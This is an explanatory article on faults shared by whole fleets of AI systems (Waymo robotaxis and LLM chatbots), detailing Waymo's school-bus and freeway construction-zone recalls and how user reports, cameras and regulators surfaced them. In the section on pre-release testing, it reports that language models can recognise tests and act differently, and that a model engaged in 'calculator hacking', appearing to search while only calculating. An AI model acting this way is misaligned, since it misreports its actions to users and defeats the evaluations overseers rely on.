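# Finding Faults Shared by a Whole AI Fleet from User Reports

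## What is a fleet-wide quirk, and why do tests before release miss it?

A fleet-wide quirk is an unintended behaviour that recurs across the copies of one AI system because every copy runs the same software. The main examples come from robotaxis, driver-assistance features in private cars, and chatbots that run on large language models. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). In California alone, it gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in September 2026 (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Language models operate on a larger scale, handling billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Companies test these systems before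 release, but the first sign of a fault is often a passenger's complaint, a bystander's video or a forum post.

A few words need fixed meanings. The *policy* is the trained or programmed system that decides what every copy does. The *fleet* is all the deployed copies of one policy, whether cars or chat sessions. A *quirk* is an unintended behaviour that recurs across copies under similar conditions, and it may be harmless or dangerous. (Researchers who study how to audit models use the word differently. In *AuditBench* (2026) a quirk is a behaviour that the experimenters planted on purpose, for an auditor to find.)

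A *user report* is any account of misbehaviour that a rider, user, owner or bystander volunteers. A *signal* is a pattern in such reports that suggests a fault nobody has yet confirmed. Drug regulators use the word similarly. The law on *Minimum requirements for the monitoring of data in the Eudravigilance database*, Europe's register of suspected side effects, requires a signal to be likely enough "to justify verificatory action". The *denominator* is the number of trips, encounters or responses in which the fault could have occurred. Nine complaints about level crossings are alarming if the cars made 100 crossings, but much less so if they made a million.

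### Why copies fail alike

Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) describes how Robert Foster, a cyclist in Austin, was behind a robotaxi from the now-closed company Cruise when it drifted into the bike lane. Foster wondered whether this was a one-off, so he waited at the intersection. Minutes later another Cruise car turned left into the same bike lane, and then another did. Waiting was a reasonable test because cars in a fleet can share a fault. It would have told him very little about human drivers, since each has different habits.

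Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on vehicle safety, explained the difference to Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*: "You lose the independence of every driver reacting differently." He calls the result a common cause failure. Economists have a related idea called algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define it as many decision-makers relying on one algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises the worry as errors that become "perfectly correlated".

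The copies in a fleet share the same probability of failing in given conditions, but they don't always fail together. Two cars encounter different scenes, and a language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time.

Sharing a policy doesn't by itself raise the number of errors, but it can give many errors the same cause. Suppose 1,000 human drivers and 1,000 robotaxis both mishandle one encounter in a thousand on average. The human mistakes come from many separate habits, and correcting one driver leaves the rest as they were. The robotaxis' mistakes may all come from one flaw, in which case they look alike, cluster in the same conditions, and continue until somebody changes the policy. For example, Waymo recalled 3,067 driving systems over a fault near school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US vehicle safety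 regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts the share with the defect at 100%, whereas a bad batch of brake parts would rarely reach every car.

The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of uses, so a fault too rare for any one person to see twice can still happen often across a fleet. A one-in-a-million fault in a chatbot that gives a billion responses a day happens about a thousand times a day. NHTSA used the same reasoning when it opened its school-bus investigation based on one media report. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that other such incidents had very likely already happened.

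Sometimes the conditions that trigger a quirk occur across a fleet at once. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Pausing to check is careful behavior for one car, but it blocks streets when hundreds do it together. Koopman points out that if 98% of a 1,000-car fleet copes with such an event, 20 cars still don't.

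### Three places where a shared fault can sit

A user who gets a bad answer doesn't see the fault behind it, which may lie in the learned policy, the software that serves the policy to users, or the instructions and settings around the policy.

Training can put a fault into the learned policy. A harmless example is ChatGPT's habit of bringing up goblins, which OpenAI traced to a reward used in training (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). Removing such a fault requires changing the training, though an added instruction can suppress it in the meantime.

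The serving software runs the model on its hardware, sends each request to a server and turns the model's probabilities into words. In August 2025 Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, and its model Claude began occasionally inserting Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this and two other problems of that summer to infrastructure alone. Anthropic fixed the stray characters by rolling back the server change.

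Instructions and settings can do similar damage even when the model and servers haven't changed. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium to spare users long waits. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and the company reversed the change in April. Robotaxis also operate under such rules. Waymo wrote its confirmation protocol for an early, smaller deployment, and the protocol had worked in smaller outages.

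Users would naturally complain that "it has got worse" in all of these cases, but the distinction matters a lot for testing. If a company tests a model thoroughly and later changes a server or a default, it is running a combination that the original tests never covered.

Many shared faults appear in only one *slice* of the traffic, a part defined by version, setting, place or user group, because the conditions that trigger them occur only there. Two users can therefore give opposite accounts of the same product and both be right. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a Waymo recall over cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes another over cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Someone who rides only on dry city streets could use the service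 for years without encountering either fault. One of the Claude Code bugs affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose testers put a policy through *n* encounters and see no failure. How high could the true failure rate still be?

Call the rate *p*, and assume that the encounters are independent. The chance that a single encounter goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now look for the largest *p* at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

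(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Any rate above 3/*n* would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such test runs, and this is what testers mean when they say they are "95% confident" that the rate is no higher. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who may otherwise take a run of operations without a complication as proof of safety.

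Suppose a robotaxi company stages 1,000 encounters with some hazard, and its policy handles every one correctly. The rule of three still gives an upper bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, on the failure rate. If the fleet meets that hazard 3,000 times a week, that rate would mean 9 failures a week. The true number may well be lower, even zero, but 1,000 successes are too few to rule out 9.

By the same arithmetic, the company would need 9,000 clean encounters to bring the upper limit down to one failure a week, three times as many as the whole fleet meets in that week. It would need 468,000 to bring the limit down to one failure a year. A failure rate well below the limit is easy to miss and still matters. If the rate were 0.03%, all 1,000 tests would come out clean about 74% of the time, but the fleet would still fail about 47 times a year.

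The problem is worse for subsets of the tests, because each subset contains fewer encounters. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule applies to subgroups of patients as well as to a whole trial. If only 50 of the 1,000 staged encounters took place in rain at night, the limit for rainy nights is about 6%, even if the overall result looks good.

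The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent and the policy stays the same. A thousand near-identical runs of one simulated scene provide much less information than a thousand different scenes. Software changes can alter the policy, and Koopman pointed out in the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman* that a change made yesterday could have made a company's cars far less safe without yet affecting its good mileage record.

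Test encounters may also not resemble real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work at OpenAI, gives three reasons to doubt the usual tests of language models. Test sets may be too narrow to include the uses that cause trouble. Their prompts are often chosen because they are hard or provoke failures, which makes them a distorted sample. And models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 98.9–100% of the traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

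Their remedy is to take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. This removes most of the artificiality, and it forecast many rates of misbehaviour fairly well. But its forecast was far too low for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. The method can also miss failures because they are rare. In the researchers' example, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

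Jones and colleagues forecast how often rare behaviours will appear after release. They sample many answers to each test query, measure how often each query produces the bad behaviour, and extrapolate from the queries that produce it most often to a much larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. But testers can only measure a behaviour they have already named, and OpenAI's staff were unlikely to write a test for goblins.

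### From occurrence to fix

Epidemiologists have long dealt with events that often go unrecorded. FoodNet, a US surveillance programme for foodborne illness, represents this as a pyramid. Many people swallow a germ, some of them fall ill, some of those see a doctor, and only a few become laboratory-confirmed cases at a health department. A fault in a fleet goes through similar stages: it occurs, someone notices it and reports it, the report reaches people who can act, and they group it with similar reports, confirm the fault, and fix it.

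People often fail to notice a fault in the first place. By Hubbard's figures, 47.9% of the miles that Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, so only people outside the car could have seen anything odd on those miles. A chatbot's user may also miss a fault, because an answer that comes from calculator hacking can look ordinary. Operators who know what to look for can instead find faults through *field monitoring*, their own review of logs and sensor data.

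Most people who do notice a failure will not report it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat pressed its thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. These figures suggest that companies should expect little feedback, but they don't measure the *reporting rate*, the share of a fault's occurrences that anyone reports, because they include praise and most turns gave no cause for complaint. In the invented example, if people notice half of the 9 weekly failures and report 2% of those, the company receives one report about every eleven weeks, during which roughly a hundred failures happen.

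Some reports also never reach the engineers. A cyclist may tell the police or a local newspaper, and a programmer may post on a forum that no engineer reads. Other reports arrive without the evidence engineers need. For instance, Anthropic's privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so a complaint posted elsewhere may come with no transcript.

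To group user reports, someone has to notice when differently worded complaints describe the same problem and when similar ones describe several. Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025 produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and the reports looked like random noise.

Engineers usually try to confirm a fault by reproducing it, but this can fail when the fault is intermittent. One of those bugs could affect a prompt on one request but not on the next. The idle-session bug in Claude Code stayed hidden from staff partly because an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most of their sessions. Failing to reproduce a fault doesn't rule it out, just as passing a larger test doesn't. Ten good answers in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of one in four.

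Finally, a fix has to reach every copy and remove the cause as well as the symptom. It can also come too late for the next version, as when OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it had found the source of the goblins. And because fixing a policy changes it, the count of encounters without a fault has to restart from zero.

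## How did Waymo's school-bus fault come to light?

A software release dated 20 August 2025 introduced the fault that led Waymo to recall 3,067 driving systems. That autumn, Waymo's engineers, NHTSA and the school district in Austin, Texas, each learned in a different way that driverless cars were passing stopped school buses. Waymo found a cause and had corrected it in every car by 17 November. But its cars kept passing stopped school buses, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry to find out why.

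### What the release changed

When a US school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. Waymo explained why some of its cars had stopped, or begun to stop, and then driven on in recall report 25E084, which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025.

Waymo designs its software to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature was in the cars before August and had not produced the fault. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. With the new predictions, the software in a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then moved the car out of the way, past the extended stop arm.

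So the fault lay in the combination, and the older feature's clean record before August didn't show how it would behave with new inputs. Waymo's remedy gives staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out priority over clearing the road. The same update made other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, which the recall report doesn't list.

### The monitoring and the video

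On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. No citation followed. Waymo lists this as the first known event, but identified it as such only later. The company recognised the fault in October, while engineers were studying a rise in the rate at which the cars passed buses with extended stop arms. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction as a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. The cars received it in batches between 5 and 17 November.

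NHTSA learned of the problem from a video. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that an Atlanta television station, WXIA-TV, aired footage in September of a Waymo car driving around a school bus. The car had come out of a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, steered around the front of the bus near students who were getting off, and drove away down the other side, past the stop arm. On 17 October NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, which is the first formal stage of a defect investigation. At that point the agency had counted only one failure report, the media report, and had received none from the public or the manufacturer. It inferred from the fleet's mileage that there had been other incidents.

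NHTSA dates the Atlanta incident to 22 September, the same day as the event in Waymo's monitoring. They may be the same event, but neither document links them. Waymo gives no location for its event and describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, whereas NHTSA describes one that initially stopped.

Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta video also differs from the cause given in the recall. The company told the Austin station KXAN, whose reporting appears in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible. If that is right, the video that set off the federal investigation may show a different problem from the one the recall addressed.

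It is unclear whether Waymo's engineers or NHTSA found the fault first. Waymo says only that its engineers found it in October, which could be before or after NHTSA opened its case on the 17th. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to explain how it had first learned of each incident and to name the reporting channel or internal process.

Only Waymo could realistically have found the mechanism, because that required access to the cars' logs and software. Outsiders probably had more influence on the recall. Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November but had not filed a recall. A week later Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had a fix and whether it planned to file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December. The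 recall report mentions only the board's review of the issue, including how often human drivers pass school buses, so it is a guess, based on the order of events, that Topka's email influenced the decision.

### Nineteen incidents and twelve citations

Topka was following up on a letter from the Austin Independent School District. The district has cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said the Atlanta incident had prompted the district to review its footage. He said no bus driver had told the district about Waymo cars (FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

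By late October the cameras had recorded 12 violations. The district's lawyer wrote to Waymo on 29 October asking for $2,100 in unpaid fines and immediate action, and Waymo replied on 5 November that it had made software updates. The district wrote again on 20 November. That letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reported 19 incidents since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five of them happened after Waymo's reply. In one of the five, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when buses run, but Waymo declined.

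The dates weaken the district's conclusion about the updates. Waymo only began installing the hotfix on 5 November and didn't reach every car until the 17th. The 19 incidents ran from 19 August to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so the last five all happened during the rollout, possibly in cars that still had the old software. Those five suggest that Waymo gave its assurance too early, but they don't show whether the hotfix worked. People who are told on the first day of a staged rollout that a fix is in place will naturally count every later failure against it.

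More puzzlingly, Waymo tied only 12 citations to the fault in its recall report, dated between 25 September and 14 November. These can't be the same 12 violations that the district had found by late October, because Waymo's list runs into mid-November. Waymo didn't explain the difference from 19. The public evidence fits several explanations, and more than one may be true.

Some of the 19 violations probably happened too early for the faulty release to have caused them. The district's count starts on 19 August, a day before the date on the release and about four weeks before Waymo deployed it widely. Atlanta schools had recorded nine Waymo violations "since May 2025", according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Any that happened in May were also too early, because the release did not yet exist.

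The recall covers cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then moved off too soon. But on video, KXAN's reporters also saw cars drive past a bus's first stop arm, halt abruptly alongside, and then pass the second. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation, told School Transportation News that some cars didn't stop before approaching the bus. Stopping late looks more like a failure to recognise the bus's signals in time than a mistaken attempt to get out of its way.

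The two counts also differ because the district counted incidents on video, while Waymo counted citations that it knew of and had linked to the fault. The event of 22 September led to no citation, so it would be missing from a list of citations even though Waymo attributes it to the fault. The recall report also doesn't say where the 12 citations were issued. If some came from Atlanta, the fault explains even fewer of Austin's 19 incidents.

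Even if all 12 came from Austin, 7 of the 19 incidents would still have no stated cause. The district could group its videos only by what the cars did, which was to pass a stopped bus, while Waymo could group events by cause. If several faults produce the same visible behaviour, correcting one should reduce the district's count but won't bring it to zero.

### After the fix

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Waymo had updated the last car, a bus camera filmed another violation. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute before the car passed (Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*). Early that month, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. Hafezizadeh said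 two or three more violations followed. In one, on 19 December, a car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to the bus.

The best-documented incident took place on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of it from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't regulate. At about 7:55 in the morning, on a road with two through-lanes each way, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming bus that was loading students. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, who advises the cars from a distance. A fourth vehicle passed before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car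 then drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed.

The recalled fault has no role in this account, because the car had stopped correctly and was still waiting when a remote agent gave it the wrong answer. This error could still point to a fault that the fleet shares, since other cars can send the same question and act on the same kind of answer. The NTSB has not yet said why the agent got it wrong. The cause could be one person's lapse, a poor view of the bus, or the way Waymo presents such questions, and the last two could affect many cars. In its December letter, NHTSA had already asked for the criteria by which the software or a remote agent may decide that a car can pass a stopped bus.

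Waymo told the newspaper whose reporting was the source for The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* that it had seen "material improvement in our performance since our software update". That may well be true, but Austin's count is too small to confirm it. The district had counted 24 incidents by mid-January, five of them in the eight weeks from 17 November to 12 January. The earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about 12 in that time. If the incidents were independent and the rate hadn't changed, the chance of five or fewer would be only about 2%. But Thanksgiving and the winter holidays fell in this period. If they removed three weeks of school, the earlier rate predicts seven or eight incidents, and the chance of five or fewer rises to about 24%.

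In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its preliminary evaluation with a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA's opening document, dated 6 November, which describes "a large number of reported incidents", "a majority" of them after 17 November 2025. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, gives the same account and adds that NHTSA will look for the causes of the later incidents.

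This is stronger evidence of a continuing problem than Austin's count alone, but most incidents could have come after the fix even if the rate fell. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and NHTSA may have counted later incidents over a much longer period. As a made-up example, if there were 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 11 in the next 35 weeks of school, the weekly rate would have fallen by about 70%. Growth in the fleet could also raise the count without any car becoming more likely to fail.

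The public can't do this calculation with real figures. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA marks both the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential and openly lists only eight citations from the Austin district. Reuters reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, fewer than the districts had reported by January.

### Are the cars better than human drivers here?

By early December 2025, Waymo believed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In January, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, that none of the events in question had involved a collision, and that Waymo was confident its cars outperformed human drivers in such encounters.

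The lack of collisions is good news, and the recall report adds that the sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians were working normally while cars passed the buses. But it is weak statistical evidence of safety, because by the rule of three, 24 illegal passes without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to about 12% per pass. The true risk is surely much lower, since most illegal passes end without a collision whoever is driving. Blad cites a survey-based estimate from an association of state school transport directors that human drivers in the US illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year. A short run of harmless passes therefore can't show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

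Waymo's record compares better with that of other drivers than the videos might suggest. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. KXAN reported that the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations for passing school buses since August 2025. Waymo's 19 incidents up to mid-November would be about one in 350 of these, though the two counts cover slightly different periods. Waymo's cars broke the law less often per encounter than other vehicles if they made up more than one in 350 of the vehicles that met stopped buses in Austin, and more often if they made up less than that.

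Peña's "thousands" of encounters can't settle this, because the figure is national and the 19 incidents are local. It may also include moving buses. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a *stopped* school bus, which would be a better denominator. Even a good average could hide a problem in one kind of situation, such as when a bus stops on the far side of a wide road.

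Waymo responded to the 2026 query by saying it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). This is encouraging because the period includes the end of one school year and the start of another, but it also includes the summer holidays, and some incidents don't lead to citations. Waymo's own logs would be better evidence.

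### What the cameras supplied that riders could not

No rider was in the car on 12 January to report anything. A rider may not see the stop arm, may not know the law, or may be glad not to wait. Even the bus drivers, who were well placed to notice, reported nothing to the district about Waymo. One reason may be that illegal passing is so common that drivers have little reason to report one more car, even a driverless one. Hafezizadeh put the district's total at a little over 7,000 violations a year, or almost 40 a day over 180 school days.

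The cameras recorded violations whether or not anyone thought them worth reporting. This protected the count from *stimulated reporting*, a rise in reports caused by publicity rather than by more occurrences. The Atlanta video prompted the district to review footage it already had, dating back to August. If the district had asked parents and drivers in October to recall any Waymo cars they had seen, it would have collected mostly recent memories, and the problem might have seemed to start with the publicity.

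The citations also made it easier to connect the incidents. Austin mails each one to the vehicle's registered owner, so every citation for a Waymo car goes to Waymo LLC. Violations by different Waymo cars therefore appear under one offender, while those by different human drivers look unrelated, as they usually are. Austin had 10,000–12,000 violations a year before the district installed its current camera system in 2024. Hafezizadeh credits the fall since then to a drop in repeat offenders, but ticketing a robotaxi doesn't make it less likely to reoffend.

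The cameras were most useful after 17 November, because they kept recording after Waymo had declared its fix complete and belonged to a school district with no stake in whether the fix had worked. Riders' complaints could hardly have shown whether it had, because a month with few complaints might only mean that fewer people had noticed the fault or bothered to report it.

But the cameras couldn't identify a cause, and they filmed only the failures, so no one at the district could count the buses for which a Waymo car had waited properly. Somebody also had to look for Waymo cars in the recordings. The cameras were running from the first day of term in August, but the district didn't recognise the pattern until October, after a video from another state prompted it to check.

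## What do riders, neighbours and cities report that crash data leave out?

None of the school-bus incidents that led to Waymo's recall involved a collision, so they would not have appeared in the main federal data on driverless cars. Those data are crash reports, which NHTSA's Standing General Order has required from companies since 2021. A robotaxi can drive into a closed lane, confuse a police officer or keep neighbours awake without hitting anything. Outsiders usually learn of these problems only when a rider, neighbour or official complains.

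### What the crash order requires

The order, as NHTSA amended it in June 2025, covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. A company has five days to report the more serious ones, including those in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car struck a pedestrian or cyclist. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The order also covers crashes to which the robotaxi's driving allegedly contributed, even if the robotaxi itself hit nothing, but it doesn't cover incidents without a collision.

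Within those limits, the order works quickly. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation on January 28. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), lists only one failure report, which Waymo had filed under the order. But a fault that causes only near misses could recur for months without generating such a report.

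### Who else keeps a record

Several other channels accept reports of behaviour that does not lead to a crash. They differ in who can use them and who sees the result.

| Channel | Who reports | What it records | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the Waymo app | Riders | A rating for a known trip, and a comment if the rider adds one | Waymo |
| Calls to city services, such as 311 | Residents and passers-by | Time, place and the caller's description | City staff, and the public if the city publishes it |
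| Police and fire accounts | Officers and firefighters | Traffic violations and interference with emergency work | The department, and others on request |
| Austin's log of autonomous-vehicle incidents | Residents and city departments | Date, place and type, such as a near miss or a blocked road | Anyone |
| California's notices of noncompliance, since July 2026 | Police officers | The alleged violation, with the time, place and car | The company and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
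| Standing General Order | The companies | Crashes that meet the thresholds | Anyone, though NHTSA may withhold details as confidential |

App feedback is the easiest of these to investigate, because Waymo knows which car the rider was in and can pull its logs. It is also the most private, because nobody outside the company can tell how many riders complained unless they post their complaints elsewhere or a regulator demands the records.

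Someone who complains to a city may not know which company's car it was, and the city has no vehicle logs to check the story against. Austin's complaint log is still useful because anyone can look through it for similar complaints. But the number of entries could rise because publicity prompted more people to report or because the fleet grew, even if the driving hadn't changed. Texas law bars cities from regulating driverless cars, so Austin can publish a pattern and complain about it but can't order a fix.

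Firefighters and police officers see things that few riders do. By August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had logged 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes two police officers looking for impaired drivers one September night in San Bruno, California. They were talking about how Waymo's cars had begun to drive more like humans when one of the cars made a U-turn in front of them despite a sign forbidding it. They switched on their lights, the car pulled over, and a Waymo employee talked to them through a speaker.

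The officers couldn't write a ticket, because California had no procedure for citing a car without a driver. Under Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, officers have been able since July 2026 to send the company a notice of noncompliance, which it must pass on to the DMV. The notice isn't a fine, but the DMV controls the company's permit to operate, so a series of notices about the same manoeuvre could matter more to Waymo than a fine would.

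### Thirteen cars in construction zones

The clearest example of a dangerous quirk that the crash order missed began in Phoenix. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. According to Waymo's later recall report to NHTSA, its Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had put in place "operational mitigations", including better awareness of closures.

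On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into active construction. Elliot Slade was a passenger in one of them, according to The Washington Times (2026). He and his partner told their story to CBS, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* ran with a video of it.

Slade told Johns (2026), in *Trapped in a haywire Waymo*, that about five minutes into a trip along Highway 101, the car reached a construction zone and tried to merge into other lanes. "There were signs. There were lights. There were cones," Slade said, and the car went through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it. In social media posts included in BroBible's *Waymo Passenger Documents Terrifying Ride As Robotaxi Flees Police*, Slade added that a remote operator had come on just beforehand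 and told the couple to keep their seatbelts on.

Waymo's committee met the day after the incidents and restricted freeway driving again. The company evidently didn't need a news story to alert it, and if Slade is right about the voice, at least one member of its remote staff was in contact with the car before it reached the cones. But when Waymo confirmed that week that it had suspended freeway rides in four cities, it cited no specific incident. Slade's account therefore described the problem to outsiders weeks before the recall report disclosed the number of cars.

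Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. According to the report, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The remedy addressed both possible causes and also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Waymo installed it across the fleet between 16 and 29 June, and started to resume freeway service on 25 June.

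In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman asks why Waymo didn't treat its earlier quick fixes as recalls from the start, and whether it was even reporting them to NHTSA. This is a fair complaint about openness, because a recall puts the fault and the remedy on public record. It is less clear that the April fix failed. The Phoenix cars missed signs at closed ramps, while the Bay Area cars passed between cones from the next lane. Better information about planned closures might have prevented the Phoenix mistakes but done little about the Bay Area ones.

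### The freeway ban and two more recalls

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents showing that Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, according to the California DMV.

The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind highway patrol vehicles running a traffic break, in which officers slow the traffic behind them. The car tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Another driver filmed it, and the video spread widely (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

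Waymo updated its software that same day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November three more cars drove into freeway lanes closed off with cones. The notice's wording suggests that the update mainly kept cars away from known closures, which wouldn't help a car that met an unexpected one.

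On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department as saying the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The DMV added that this happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo replied that the recent encounters on Highway 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, but it also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, which Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter also reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

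The word "isolated" is hard to defend for a fleet whose cars had done much the same thing in April, May, October and November. But the autumn incidents don't prove that the June remedy failed. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, and the November one also covers the sixth. By November Waymo was also offering freeway rides in Austin, which wasn't among the cities where it had suspended them in May. New hardware, new roads or a later software release could each have caused a similar mistake for a different reason.

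Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One covers entry into closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed. The other covers intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the cars for that fault on 6 November.

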